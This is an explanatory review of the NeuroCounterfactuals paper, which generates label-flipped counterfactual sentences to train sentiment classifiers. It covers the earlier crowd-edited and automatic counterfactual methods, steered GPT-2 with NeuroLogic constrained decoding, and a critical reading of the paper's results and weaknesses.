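# NeuroCounterfactuals: Larger Edits in Counterfactual Training Data for Text Classifiers

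## Spurious correlations and the case for small edits

NeuroCounterfactuals is a method for making extra training data for sentiment classifiers, programs that label a review positive or negative. It takes a sentence from a movie review and writes a new one that keeps the original's main concepts but expresses the opposite opinion. *NeuroCounterfactuals* presents the method as a step beyond the small word-level edits that most earlier methods relied on. Phillip Howard, Gadi Singer, Vasudev Lal, Yejin Choi and Swabha Swayamdipta, from Intel Labs, the Allen Institute for AI, the University of Southern California and the University of Washington, published the paper in December 2022 in the Findings of EMNLP, a companion volume to the Conference on Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing.

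All this work addresses spurious correlations, which are links between a feature and a label that hold in the data even though the feature does not determine the label. *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals* (Wang and Culotta, 2020) gives an example from Amazon's Kindle store: "This was a free book that sounded boring to me." The review is negative because of "boring", but "free" also appears often in negative Kindle reviews. A classifier trained on Kindle reviews therefore gives "free" a negative weight and makes mistakes on favourable reviews of free books.

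A counterfactual is a text edited so that its correct label changes. Here, replacing "boring" with "interesting" changes the label. Counterfactual data augmentation adds such texts to the training data. If every negative sentence containing "free" had a positive counterfactual that kept the word, "free" would occur equally often under both labels and would not help predict either. In practice, only some sentences get a counterfactual. In Wang and Culotta's experiment, the weight on "free" moved from −1.41 to −0.919, which is weaker but still far from zero.

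Researchers disagree about which correlations are spurious. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, use a causal test: a feature is spurious if changing it would not change the correct label. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, use a much stricter definition, under which every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious. This includes the correlation between "amazing" and praise, because a competent reader knows that the word can appear in a sarcastic or negated sentence. Formally, they require *p*(*y* | *x*ᵢ) = 0.5 for each feature *x*ᵢ in a two-label task.

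They also model how real data depart from that ideal. Suppose a person collecting reviews discards each negative review containing "amazing" with probability *r*. Among the "amazing" reviews that remain, the positive share is 1/(2 − *r*), so discarding half of the negative ones leaves two-thirds positive. Collecting more reviews in the same way makes this skew easier to detect but does not reduce it. By this standard, swapping "boring" for "interesting" corrects the skew for "free" but not for "boring", which still predicts a negative label. Most work on sentiment counterfactuals follows the causal test and treats "boring" as legitimate evidence.

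### Paying people to flip reviews

Kaushik and colleagues built the dataset on which most of this work depends. They took reviews from the Internet Movie Database (IMDb) and hired workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, to edit them. They asked the workers to make the opposite label apply, keep the review coherent, and change nothing unnecessarily. A revision took about five minutes in the pilot studies and paid $0.65. Two workers revised each review. The researchers inspected the results, rejected roughly 2%, and kept one revision per original, leaving 1,707 reviews with revised counterparts for training, 245 for validation, and 488 for testing.

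Workers were told to change little, but their edits were more inventive than that instruction might suggest. One changed "thoroughly captivating" to "thoroughly mind numbing" in a review of a thriller, another added sarcastic quotation marks, and another changed a rating from 3 stars to 8. There was also no single correct way to make a small edit, and when two workers revised the same review, the positions they changed overlapped by only about 25% on average.

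The argument for small edits depends on the third instruction. Linear models, which add up a weight for each word, had treated "horror" as a strong sign of a negative review and "romantic" as a sign of a positive one, though both words describe a genre. A worker who rewrites a negative review of a horror film as a positive one has no reason to change the word "horror", so it appears once under each label, as does every other word the worker leaves alone. None of those words can then predict the label, and nobody has to list suspicious words beforehand. Unnecessary changes would weaken this guarantee, because each one removes a word from the matched pair and adds another that might have its own correlation with the label.

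To test the idea, Kaushik and colleagues trained several classifiers, first on the originals alone and then on the originals and revisions together. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of three of them: a support vector machine (SVM), a linear model; a Bi-LSTM, a small neural network that reads text in both directions; and BERT, a larger network already trained on a lot of general text.

| Classifier | Trained on originals: original test | Trained on originals: revised test | Trained on both: original test | Trained on both: revised test |
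|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 80.0 | 51.0 | 83.7 | 87.3 |
| Bi-LSTM | 79.3 | 55.7 | 81.7 | 92.0 |
| BERT | 87.4 | 82.2 | 88.5 | 95.1 |

(The paper's text gives 81.7% for the Bi-LSTM trained on both; its results table has 81.5%.)

The SVM's accuracy fell to chance level, and the Bi-LSTM's fell to little better. These drops overstate what would happen in ordinary use, because the revised test reviews reverse the old correlations instead of just removing them. If most horror reviews were negative, most revised horror reviews are positive, so a classifier that relies on "horror" does worse than one that doesn't use the word. Accuracy also dropped in the other direction, with a Bi-LSTM trained only on revised reviews scoring 89.1% on revised reviews and 62.5% on originals.

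The improvement from training on both sets did not come from having twice as many examples, since the Bi-LSTM scored only 59.6% on the revised test when trained on 3,400 original reviews and no revisions. BERT did slightly worse on original reviews after training on the mixed set, scoring 88.5%, compared with 90.2% after training on the same number of originals.

A more troubling possibility is that the classifiers learned how these particular workers edit. BERT could tell revised reviews from originals 77.3% of the time, so the edits do leave traces. This is much less of a concern in out-of-domain tests, which use kinds of text absent from the training data. BERT trained on the mixed set beat BERT trained on the same number of originals on Amazon reviews (85.1% against 80.0%), tweets (82.9% against 79.3%) and Yelp reviews (89.4% against 85.3%). One of the five models did slightly worse on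 Amazon, but these gains are still the strongest evidence for the method.

In a follow-up, *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020) examined why the method works. Their toy model has a causal feature *x*₁, which determines the label through *y* = *ax*₁ + noise, and a non-causal feature *x*₂, which is correlated with *x*₁ only because the two share a common cause. A linear regression fitted to exact values of *x*₁ gives *x*₁ the weight *a* and *x*₂ the weight zero. If *x*₁ is measured with error, some of the weight shifts to *x*₂, because *x*₂ then helps to estimate the true value of *x*₁, and more error shifts more weight. Review text has no literal measurement error, but they argue that a network's imperfect representation of language has a similar effect. A revised pair includes both states of *x*₁ while *x*₂ stays fixed, so *x*₂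 no longer helps to predict the label.

The authors call this analysis speculative, but they could test its prediction that scrambling the passages that justify a label would hurt a classifier badly on new kinds of text, while scrambling everything else would do little harm there. An SVM that scored 79.9% on Yelp reviews lost about 28.7% when random words replaced the justifying passages in its training data. When random words replaced the rest of the text instead, accuracy fell by about 10% on IMDb and rose by 1.5% on Yelp.

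BERT's smaller drop in the table suggests there may be less left to fix. Kaushik and colleagues suggest that its pretraining exposed it to text in which the spurious patterns did not hold. Yang, Li and colleagues (2021) found in *Exploring the Efficacy of Automatically Generated Counterfactuals for Sentiment Analysis* that the benefit of counterfactual data shrinks as models grow. On original IMDb reviews, their automatic counterfactuals raised the accuracy of the basic BERT model by 3.2 points and that of a larger BERT model by 0.6 points, while XLNet-Large, another large pretrained model, lost 0.4 points.

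More recently, Ravuru and Srivastava (*UNMASK*, 2026) used a language model to propose surface patterns, edited each pattern out of a text while preserving its meaning, and measured whether the classifier's prediction changed. BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns they tested in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They found no pattern that the sentiment classifiers relied on. This kind of search can miss subtler cues, but reliance on spurious patterns in sentiment classification seems to be a much smaller problem for pretrained models than the Bi-LSTM's collapse implies.

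### Contrast sets

Small edits also make good test examples. An ordinary test set usually comes from the same collection process as the training set, so it has the same gaps, and a classifier can score well by exploiting them. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) proposes contrast sets, which experts build by editing existing test examples slightly, usually in ways that change the correct label.

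Contrast sets are based on the idea of a local decision boundary. Around a test example *x*, this boundary consists of every nearby text *x*′ with its correct label *y*′, where "nearby" means that the distance *d*(*x*, *x*′) is below some threshold ε. A contrast set is a sample of these labelled texts. Nobody has a satisfactory formula for the distance between two reviews, so in practice experts judge which texts are nearby. Results are reported as plain accuracy and as consistency, which is the share of contrast sets in which a classifier labels every example correctly, including the original. A classifier that has merely memorised the tone of a certain kind of review may label the original correctly but its edited neighbour incorrectly, in which case the set does not count towards its consistency.

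The IMDb edits used the same reviews as Kaushik and colleagues, so that researchers could compare expert edits with crowd edits. Three annotators spent about 70 hours writing and checking them. In one, a viewer who was "extremely tolerant" and felt "quite sick by the end" became "extremely amused" and "quite happy". BERT's accuracy fell from 93.8% on the 488 original test reviews to 84.2% on the edited ones, and its consistency was 77.8%. People scored 94.3% on a sample of originals and 93.9% on edited reviews, so the edits were not simply harder or more confusing. IMDb had one of the smaller declines among the study's ten datasets. On DROP, a test of reading comprehension with numbers, a model's score fell from 79.9 to 54.2.

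Gardner and colleagues wanted a dataset's own authors to write its contrast sets, because those authors know best what the dataset is supposed to test and may struggle to explain it to crowd workers. They were sceptical of automatic generation because it is hard to write rules that move an example across the decision boundary, and doing so in most cases "presupposes a model that can already perform the intended task". For example, a program that could reliably turn a negative review into a positive one would already be good at classifying sentiment.

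Contrast sets are for testing, and their creators kept them out of training so that classifiers could not learn the habits of the people who wrote them. The crowd revisions are mainly for training, although 488 of them also serve as a test. Howard and colleagues use both collections to test their own method. A classifier that fails on a contrast set has the boundary wrong near some example, but one that scores well may still have it wrong elsewhere, because the set covers only the few neighbours that the experts wrote.

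### Two automatic editors

Human editing costs $0.65 per revision, which becomes expensive for large datasets, and two groups tried to automate it. Howard and colleagues later used both systems as baselines.

Wang and Culotta train a simple classifier and list the words to which it gives large weights. Some of these words are spurious, so the program tests each one. It removes the word from a review and searches for the closest match among reviews with the opposite label, each also missing one listed word. "This was an amazing book" and "This was a boring book" match in this way. If the best match has a similarity above 0.95, the word counts as causal. On IMDb, 32 words passed this test, and human annotators agreed that 27 of them were causal. The program then replaces every causal word in a review with an antonym whose weight in the classifier has the opposite sign, and flips the label.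 It does not check whether the new review expresses the new opinion.

On full-length IMDb reviews, this raised a linear classifier's accuracy on the crowd-revised test from 61.5% to 74.4%, but lowered it on original reviews from 81.6% to 74.2%. Human revisions did better on both, at 86.9% and 81.8%. The short word list was a large part of the problem, since accuracy on the revised test rose to 85.7% when people supplied 282 causal words. Small edits may also lack variety, and *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) argues that changing only a few of the features that determine a label can be worse than no augmentation.

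Yang and colleagues instead begin with the words in a sentence that a sentiment dictionary lists under the sentence's own label. They hide each word in turn and measure how much the classifier's output changes from its output on the full sentence. They treat words that cause a large change as causal terms. They create one version of a review by removing the most important term, such as the "No" in "No laughs throughout the movie". They create another by replacing the causal terms. A language model proposes 100 words that could fill each gap, and the program picks from those with the opposite sentiment. This changed "badly directed, badly acted and boring" to "well directed, well acted and entertaining".

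When these replacements do not change the classifier's prediction, the program swaps other influential words, such as "her" for "their", until the prediction changes. A filter then compares each result with its original using MoverScore, a similarity score based on word embeddings (numerical representations of words), and keeps those above 0.55. That was the lowest score among the human revisions, which averaged 0.74.

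BERT did slightly better with these automatic edits than with human ones on all three out-of-domain tests: 84.7% against 83.3% on Amazon reviews, 83.8% against 82.8% on tweets, and 87.9% against 86.6% on Yelp. The filter seems to matter, since training on counterfactuals it would have rejected lowered accuracy on Yelp to 79.0%, below the 84.3% that BERT reached on original reviews alone. But rejected examples may also differ from accepted ones in fluency and correctness, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of edit size.

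Both editors depend on finding a word to change, and some reviews do not have one. Yang and colleagues give the example of a reviewer who advises watching a film only if someone has a gun to your head. The review is clearly negative, but it contains no sentiment word to remove or replace.

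## The case for larger edits and how the method makes them

Howard and colleagues argue for loose counterfactuals, which keep the original's main concepts but may reword the rest, because a program that can rewrite most of a sentence doesn't have to find a sentiment word to replace. They think word swaps tend to produce unnatural sentences with little variety and often leave the opinion unchanged. Loose counterfactuals differ more from the original, but Howard and colleagues think more realistic text and a better chance of flipping the label justify this.

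One of Howard and colleagues' examples is a sentence about a video game, found among the movie reviews. The reviewer regrets having to rent a Dreamcast, an old games console, but adds "I can't wait to buy it for PS2", so the label is positive. Wang and Culotta's program changed "Unfortunately" to "Fortunately", so the sentence stayed positive. Yang and colleagues' program only deleted text, and Howard and colleagues marked the sentiment of the result as unclear. Of the two variants of their own method, NeuroCFs-np kept the sentence up to "i can't" and finished it with "recommend it for ps2 or xbox". NeuroCFs-1g kept only the first word and wrote "Unfortunately it's not nearly as good as the dreamcast ps2 version."

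Both rewrites are negative, as intended. The original is hard to flip by swapping words because its enthusiasm lies in "can't wait", which contains no positive word, while "unfortunately" is already negative. A language model only has to end the sentence differently. But the phrase "dreamcast ps2 version" makes no sense, since Dreamcast and PS2 were rival consoles. The Xbox isn't in the original either, because the method allows extra concepts. One NeuroCFs-1g output in the paper's appendix is incoherent and reads, in full, "Crash crash, anti racism position, asian stereotypes, and."

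Larger edits also lose much of the balance that small edits provide, because the only words that still appear under both labels are the ones the program keeps. The choice of which words to keep therefore matters a lot.

### Choosing the concepts

The paper illustrates the method with a negative review that complains of a movie's "unintelligible" analogies. A minimal edit turns this into praise for a "loose collection of intelligible analogies", which sounds odd as praise for a film. Howard and colleagues' method instead keeps "movie", "collection", "analogies" and "plot devices", but can drop "unintelligible" and "ill-conceived".

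*NeuroCounterfactuals* finds such concepts with COCO-EX, a tool from Becker, Korfhage and Frank (2021) that links phrases in a text to ConceptNet. ConceptNet is a network of everyday facts, such as "dog is a domestic animal", partly written by volunteers on the web. Its entries are free text, so "bake cake" and "baking cakes" are separate, and some, such as "there" and "it's", are useless as concepts.

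COCO-EX works in four steps:

1. A parser extracts noun, verb and adjective phrases, and splits long ones into shorter pieces.
2. The program reduces words to their dictionary forms and drops articles, pronouns, adverbs and similar words.
3. It looks up ConceptNet entries that contain the remaining words. For "walk the dog", it looks for entries that contain both "walk" and "dog".
4. It removes entries that differ too much from the phrase. For "dog", this excludes "it's raining cats and dogs".

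Becker and colleagues compared COCO-EX with plain string matching on 50 quiz questions from two collections. In the first collection, annotators judged 190 of the 192 concepts from COCO-EX informative, against 152 of 220 from string matching. In the second, the figures were 104 of 145 for COCO-EX and 92 of 148 for string matching. However, string matching found all the meaningful concepts for 16 of the 25 questions in the second collection, and COCO-EX did so for 14. These results may not carry over to movie reviews, which are quite different from quiz questions.

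Howard and colleagues say that most of the extracted concepts are nouns, and that the mapping "implicitly ensures" that sentiment words are excluded. "Ensures" seems too strong, because COCO-EX also extracts adjective phrases, and nouns can express opinions too. For example, the required words for a sentence complaining about a film of *Wuthering Heights* included "talents" and "guts".

It is also unclear how much ConceptNet adds. Howard and colleagues tried a simpler version that required noun phrases found by spaCy, a standard language-processing library, instead of ConceptNet concepts. The resulting counterfactuals had an average MoverScore of only 0.15 against the ConceptNet versions, so the choice changes the output. The paper says the ConceptNet versions are closer to the originals, but this score can't show that because it compares the two sets of counterfactuals with each other. The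 paper reports no classifier trained on the noun-phrase version.

### Steering the sentiment

The new opinion comes from a sentiment steer, a language model fine-tuned only on positive or only on negative text. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Fine-tuning on positive text makes words that lead towards praise more probable. The program uses the positive steer for the review with the unintelligible analogies.

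Both steering models are versions of GPT-2 Large, a language model from 2019, and come from *DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021), which Swayamdipta and Choi co-authored. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned each on about 4,000 movie reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. They say the reviews came from SST-5, which has five sentiment levels, but Howard and colleagues say they came from SST-2, the two-label version, including its test portion.

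DExperts combines a general model with a positive and a negative steer. At each step, the three models give every possible token the raw scores *z*, *z*⁺ and *z*⁻, respectively. DExperts computes *z* + α(*z*⁺ − *z*⁻) for each token and converts the results into probabilities. The number α sets how strongly the steers influence the text, and a negative α pushes towards negative text. Howard and colleagues drop this combination and generate directly from one steer.

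Liu and colleagues had tested single steers as a baseline, using an automatic classifier to label the output. The positive steer produced positive text in 79.8% of cases on openings that ordinary GPT-2 continued positively about half the time, compared with 94.5% for the full combination. On openings that GPT-2 always continued negatively, the figures were 43.8% for the positive steer and 36.4% for the combination. The negative steer produced negative text from positive openings in about 38% of cases. A steer is therefore much less effective when it has to reverse an opinion that the opening already expresses, which is a good reason to start from neutral text.

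The single steers also produced less fluent text than the combination. Liu and colleagues found that the single steers tended to turn every subject towards movies, which is a serious fault in a general-purpose text generator but matters little for movie reviews.

### Searching for a sentence with the right words

Only steering the model toward positive sentiment might produce praise for a different film, and classifiers trained on text generated this way mostly did worse. To keep the original review's concepts, Howard and colleagues use constrained decoding, which requires given words to appear in the generated text. Their algorithm, NeuroLogic, comes from *NeuroLogic Decoding* (Lu, West and colleagues, 2020).

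NeuroLogic takes its requirements as a logical formula in conjunctive normal form, a list of clauses that must all be true:

(*D*₁ ∨ … ∨ *D*ᵢ) ∧ … ∧ (*D*ₖ ∨ … ∨ *D*ₙ)

Each *D* is a statement that a certain word or phrase appears in the text. The symbol ∨ means "or" and ∧ means "and", so each bracket is a clause that any one of its statements can satisfy. For the running example, the formula is:

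(Movie ∨ movie) ∧ (Plot Devices ∨ plot devices) ∧ (Collection ∨ collection) ∧ (Analogies ∨ analogies)

Each concept may therefore appear with or without capitals, but all four must appear. NeuroLogic then looks for a sentence that is likely under the steer and satisfies as many clauses as possible:

*ŷ* = arg max [ *p*⁺(*y* | *x*) − λ′ Σⱼ (1 − *C*ⱼ) ]

Here *y* is a possible sentence, and *x* is the opening taken from the original. The term *p*⁺(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the positive steer gives to *y* after that opening. *C*ⱼ is 1 if the sentence satisfies clause *j* and 0 if it doesn't, so the sum counts the missing concepts. The weight λ′ is large, so each missing concept lowers the total a lot. "Arg max" picks the sentence with the highest total, which is *ŷ*. To make a negative counterfactual, the program uses *p*⁻, the negative steer's probability.

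No computer could check every possible sentence, so NeuroLogic uses a form of beam search. This builds sentences from left to right and keeps a fixed number of partial ones at each step, 20 in this case. Ordinary beam search keeps the most probable, which could discard a sentence just as it begins a required phrase. NeuroLogic therefore adds a bonus for partial matches:

*f*(*y*≤ₜ) = log *p*⁺(*y*≤ₜ | *x*) + λ₁ max(|*â*| / |*a*|)

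Here *y*≤ₜ is the text up to step *t*, and *f* is its score. *a* is a required phrase that has not yet appeared in full, and *â* is the part of *a* that the text currently ends with. Vertical bars denote length in tokens, and "max" selects the phrase that is furthest along. If the phrase is "apple tree" and the text reads "The boy climbs an apple", the fraction is one half.

Howard and colleagues write λ for both weights. The separate symbols here follow *NeuroLogic A\*esque Decoding* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2021), which describes a later version of the algorithm. Howard and colleagues also report a "reward factor for in-progress constraint satisfaction" of β = 1.25, but β does not appear in their formulas. The description fits λ₁, the weight on the partial match. In *NeuroLogic Decoding*, β instead controls how many levels of clause satisfaction survive pruning. That seems to be the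 "tolerance" that Howard and colleagues set to 2.

With λ₁ at 1.25, completing half of the phrase "apple tree" earns a bonus of 0.625. Because the score uses logarithms, adding this bonus is the same as multiplying the text's probability by about 1.87. That can change the choice between words with similar probabilities, but it won't make up for a word being very unlikely.

After scoring the candidates, NeuroLogic chooses which to keep:

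- **Pruning** removes candidates that rank too low on probability or on the number of satisfied clauses. It also removes any that have broken a requirement for good. That rule matters when a formula forbids words, but these formulas only require words, and a missing word can always come later.
- **Grouping** puts together candidates that have satisfied the same clauses. Howard and colleagues describe the groups as based on the number of clauses, but the original algorithm uses the exact set. A text that has used "movie" and one that has used "analogies" therefore go into different groups.
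- **Selection** takes the best candidate from each group, then the second best from each, and so on until the beam is full.

As an example of one step, suppose the text must contain "apple tree" and "oak", the words so far are "The boy climbs an", and the beam holds three candidates. The probabilities in this table are invented. The scores omit the first four words, which add the same amount to every score, and all four candidates survive pruning.

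| Next word | Invented probability | Log probability | Bonus | Score | Clause satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| old | 0.30 | −1.20 | 0 | −1.20 | none |
| enormous | 0.12 | −2.12 | 0 | −2.12 | none |
| apple | 0.08 | −2.53 | 0.625 | −1.90 | none |
| oak | 0.03 | −3.51 | 0 | −3.51 | "oak" |

Ordinary beam search would keep "old", "enormous" and "apple", and drop "oak". NeuroLogic puts "oak" in its own group because it satisfies a clause, and puts the other three words in another. It keeps the best of each group, "oak" and "old". The last place goes to "apple", because the bonus lifts it above "enormous". If the next word is "tree", the phrase is complete and the bonus ends, but the candidate now belongs to a group that has satisfied a clause. If the next word is "pie", the match goes back to zero.

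At the end, the program finds the sentences that satisfy the most clauses and picks the most probable one. That sentence usually includes every concept, but not always. On CommonGen, a benchmark that asks for a sentence containing a given set of everyday words, NeuroLogic raised the share of words included from 82.2% to 97.7% for a GPT-2 model trained on the task. Lu and colleagues report 96.7% for GPT-2 without that training, which is a closer comparison because the steers aren't trained on the task either.

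The constraints also apply only to strings of letters, so an output can contain a required word but use it in a different sense. In the *Wuthering Heights* example, the original says that the filmmakers "had the guts" to use the title. NeuroCFs-1g writes that "the film guts its source material", and NeuroCFs-np calls the film "gutsier". In another example, a complaint about a motorcycle in a game becomes praise for a film in which the motorcycle is "a game changer", where "game" no longer refers to a game.

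### Two variants and what they cost

The two variants differ only in the opening, *x*, from which the steered language model generates the rest of the text. NeuroCFs-1g uses the first token of the original. NeuroCFs-np uses the longest neutral opening, which keeps more of the original. For example, "It's maybe the worst comedy spoof ever made" becomes "It's maybe the best spoof comedy I've seen in a long time."

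To find this opening, the program considers every opening that has at least four tokens and leaves at least one concept in the remaining text. It keeps the longest one that an off-the-shelf five-level sentiment classifier labels neutral. Some sentences have no such opening. Punctuation counts as tokens, so the first four tokens of "Long, boring, blasphemous." already include "boring", and those of "I really liked the black and white cinematography" include "liked". NeuroCFs-np therefore tends to leave out sentences that begin with an opinion.

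The originals were 8,173 training sentences that Wang and Culotta took from IMDb reviews. They kept sentences containing words that strongly predicted a label, and gave each sentence its review's label. In a check of 500 sentences, 96.8% of these labels were correct. Howard and colleagues used sentences because decoding full-length reviews was too slow.

| Method | Counterfactuals | Relative to 8,173 originals |
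|---|---|---|
| NeuroCFs-1g | 7,264 | 89% |
| NeuroCFs-np | 4,732 | 58% |
| Wang and Culotta | 2,571 | 31% |
| Yang and colleagues | 2,203 | 27% |

Larger edits have a clear advantage by this count, because steered generation can continue almost any sentence. But the count includes every sentence the program produced, and people who judged a small sample found that fewer than half had the intended label.

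Generating the counterfactuals took 75 minutes on 32 GPUs, or 40 GPU-hours. If that time covers both variants, each counterfactual took about 12 seconds of GPU time. Generation needed no human editors, although the steers relied on labelled reviews.

This steering may also leave traces in the text. In one of the paper's tables, two of the four NeuroCFs-np examples end with "in a long time", and both are positive. Four examples are too few to establish a pattern, but if the phrase is common in positive examples, a classifier could learn to treat it as a sign of praise. Howard and colleagues acknowledge that automatically written and labelled text may introduce new spurious correlations.

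The method is designed for single English sentences with two possible sentiment labels. Other tasks would need a steer for each label, which is feasible when a label describes the whole text, such as toxic or non-toxic. This is much harder for multiple-choice questions, where the answers change from one question to the next, so there is no fixed label on which to train a steer.

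## Do the generated examples train a better classifier?

To test whether loose counterfactuals help train a better classifier, Howard and colleagues trained RoBERTa-base, a 125-million-parameter pretrained network of the same type as BERT, on several versions of the training data. One version contained only the 8,173 original sentences. Each of the others added counterfactuals from one source: NeuroCFs-1g, NeuroCFs-np, one of the two automatic word editors, or Kaushik and colleagues' crowd workers. Because training involves chance, they trained on each version 30 times with different random seeds and averaged the results.

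The crowd workers and the program by Yang and colleagues had edited whole reviews, so the experiment used versions of those edited reviews split into sentences. This may have put both sets of examples at a disadvantage, because a sentence can be given its review's new label without containing any of the edits.

Three of the eight tests contain 488 full-length IMDb reviews each: the originals, crowd workers' revisions of them, and experts' edits from the contrast sets. Two more use SST-2, the collection of movie review sentences used for the sentiment steers. One is the SST-2 test set, and the other is a set of small edits to those test sentences, which a program called Polyjuice generated and people labelled. The last three are the out-of-domain tests on tweets, Yelp reviews and Amazon reviews. The table gives the mean accuracy in percent.

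| Test (number of examples) | No counterfactuals | Yang and colleagues | Wang and Culotta | NeuroCFs-1g | NeuroCFs-np | Crowd workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb originals (488) | 93.22 | 92.15 | 92.88 | 92.60 | 92.66 | 92.63 |
| IMDb crowd revisions (488) | 92.07 | 91.99 | 94.03 | 93.36 | 95.03 | 97.34 |
| IMDb contrast sets (488) | 86.85 | 86.67 | 89.69 | 89.04 | 90.85 | 95.22 |
| SST-2 (1,821) | 90.30 | 89.46 | 89.26 | 92.63 | 92.27 | 89.73 |
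| Polyjuice (3,014) | 84.74 | 86.90 | 85.97 | 87.11 | 88.35 | 90.10 |
| Twitter (4,678) | 77.94 | 76.37 | 77.09 | 77.98 | 78.80 | 81.28 |
| Yelp (38,000) | 94.71 | 94.23 | 94.47 | 95.01 | 94.51 | 93.94 |
| Amazon (941,534) | 90.35 | 89.97 | 90.88 | 92.32 | 92.24 | 91.96 |

NeuroCFs-np helped most on the contrast sets, where accuracy rose from 86.85% to 90.85%, or about 20 more of the 488 reviews classified correctly. On out-of-domain data, accuracy rose by 1.89 points on Amazon reviews and 0.86 on tweets, but fell by 0.20 on Yelp reviews. The gain on tweets is smaller than the usual variation between seeds. On the original IMDb reviews, accuracy fell by 0.56 points, and every other source of counterfactuals lowered it too.

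NeuroCFs-np beat Yang and colleagues' program on all eight tests and Wang and Culotta's on seven, although it led the latter by only 0.04 points on Yelp. NeuroCFs-1g, which makes larger changes, did better than Wang and Culotta's antonym swaps on all three out-of-domain tests, but worse on both the crowd revisions and the contrast sets, despite supplying almost three times as many counterfactuals. So larger edits seem to work better on new kinds of text, but not necessarily on reviews that someone has edited slightly.

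The crowd workers' counterfactuals were clearly the best on both sets of edited IMDb reviews. Howard and colleagues suggest this may be because the training and test examples come from similar sources. That is plausible for the crowd revisions, but it can't explain the result on tweets, where the crowd workers' counterfactuals led NeuroCFs-np by 2.48 points. Howard and colleagues also say their method surpasses human counterfactuals in most out-of-domain settings, and it does on Yelp and Amazon. But the lead on Amazon is only 0.28 points, and the human counterfactuals have the higher average over the three tests, at 89.1% against 88.5%.

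### Equal amounts of data

Adding counterfactuals also makes the training set larger, and more data of any kind might have helped. Huang, Liu and Bowman tested this for natural language inference in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020). They trained RoBERTa-base on about 8,300 examples, made up of 1,700 originals and crowd workers' small edits, and compared this with training on 8,300 ordinary examples and on the 1,700 originals alone.

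Adding the counterfactuals to the 1,700 originals improved results on text from other sources, but the combined set did no better than the same number of ordinary examples. When one test added the irrelevant phrase "and false is not true" to each example, training with counterfactuals gave worse results than training on the originals alone or on the ordinary examples. Huang and colleagues speculate that the edits strengthened an existing link between negation words and the label "contradiction". They also found that the edited data was less varied, with 42,500 distinct four-word sequences compared with 60,200 in the ordinary data. They conclude that paying for edits has no obvious value if editing an example takes a worker as long as writing a new one.

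The lack of variety is a reason to try larger edits, and Howard and colleagues cite the study in support of their approach. They also compared training sets of equal size, which addresses the objection about quantity. Each set had 8,173 examples, and 2,203 of these were counterfactuals in every set except the ordinary one.

| Test | Originals only | With NeuroCFs-np | With crowd revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
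| IMDb originals | 93.22 | 92.87 | 93.09 |
| IMDb crowd revisions | 92.07 | 94.75 | 96.06 |
| IMDb contrast sets | 86.85 | 89.99 | 92.81 |
| SST-2 | 90.30 | 92.04 | 90.99 |
| Polyjuice | 84.74 | 87.64 | 88.48 |
| Twitter | 77.94 | 78.72 | 80.30 |
| Yelp | 94.71 | 94.76 | 94.52 |
| Amazon | 90.35 | 91.87 | 91.87 |

Most of the improvement remains, so the size of the training set can't explain it. NeuroCFs-np beat both automatic editors on every test here, and Howard and colleagues report that all these differences are statistically significant. NeuroCFs-1g again trailed Wang and Culotta on the contrast sets (88.20% against 89.41%), but it scored highest of any source on Yelp reviews and highest of any automatic method on tweets.

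However, the comparison doesn't show that small edits caused Huang and colleagues' result. The crowd workers' small edits also beat ordinary data on six of the eight tests. Counterfactuals may be more useful for sentiment than for language inference. The mix of training data also differed, with counterfactuals making up 27% here and about 80% in the language inference study.

This comparison also leaves out some labelled data. An appendix by Liu and colleagues lists 4,963 positive and 4,650 negative reviews as training data for the steers, somewhat more than the 4,000 each that their main text mentions. NeuroCFs-np therefore drew on 9,613 labelled movie review sentences that the ordinary training set did not include. NeuroCounterfactuals does not report a stricter test that would have given those sentences directly to the ordinary classifier, to see whether turning them into counterfactuals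 adds anything.

### Weaknesses in the tests

The same 9,613 sentences make the SST-2 results hard to interpret. That number is the size of the whole SST-2 collection, including the test portion, so the steers were trained on the sentences later used to test the classifier, and then generated part of the classifier's training data.

In a footnote, Howard and colleagues reply that the classifier is unlikely to have seen SST-2 directly, because the steers wrote counterfactuals of IMDb sentences. This makes wholesale copying unlikely, but the steers could still have passed on phrases from the test sentences, together with the correct label. Even without copying, they would tend to write in the style of SST-2. The results fit this concern. In the full comparison, only the two NeuroCFs variants improved accuracy on SST-2, and NeuroCFs-1g, which leaves more of the writing to the steer, improved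 it more. The Polyjuice test has a similar problem because it consists of edited SST-2 sentences. However, the crowd workers' counterfactuals, which involved no steer, improved accuracy there more than either NeuroCFs variant did.

Another weakness concerns the small IMDb tests. The significance tests compare results across the 30 seeds, so they show whether a difference would probably persist if someone trained the classifiers again. They don't show whether it would persist with a different set of 488 reviews. For a classifier with accuracy *p* on *N* test examples, the standard error from the choice of examples is

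√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*)

For NeuroCFs-np on the contrast sets, this is about 1.3 percentage points. On the much larger Amazon test, it is about 0.03.

These figures overstate the uncertainty about the difference between two classifiers, because both tend to fail on the same difficult reviews. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) therefore recommends a paired comparison, which looks at the difference between the two on each example:

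*z* = (*Ā* − *B̄*) / SE[*A* − *B*]

Here *Ā* and *B̄* are the two accuracies, and SE[*A* − *B*] is the standard error of the average difference. A value of *z* above about 2 is unlikely to be due to chance.

Howard and colleagues don't report results for individual reviews, but hypothetical counts can illustrate how secure the gains are. On the contrast sets, NeuroCFs-np beat Wang and Culotta's antonym swaps by 1.16 points, or about six reviews. If it was right on 15 reviews that the other method got wrong, and wrong on nine that the other got right, *z* would be only about 1.2. Its gain over using no counterfactuals was about 20 reviews. If 30 reviews improved and ten got worse, *z* would be about 3.2. On the contrast sets, the gain over no counterfactuals is therefore more secure than the lead over antonym swaps. The Amazon gain is the most secure out-of-domain result, because it holds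 across seeds and the test set is large.

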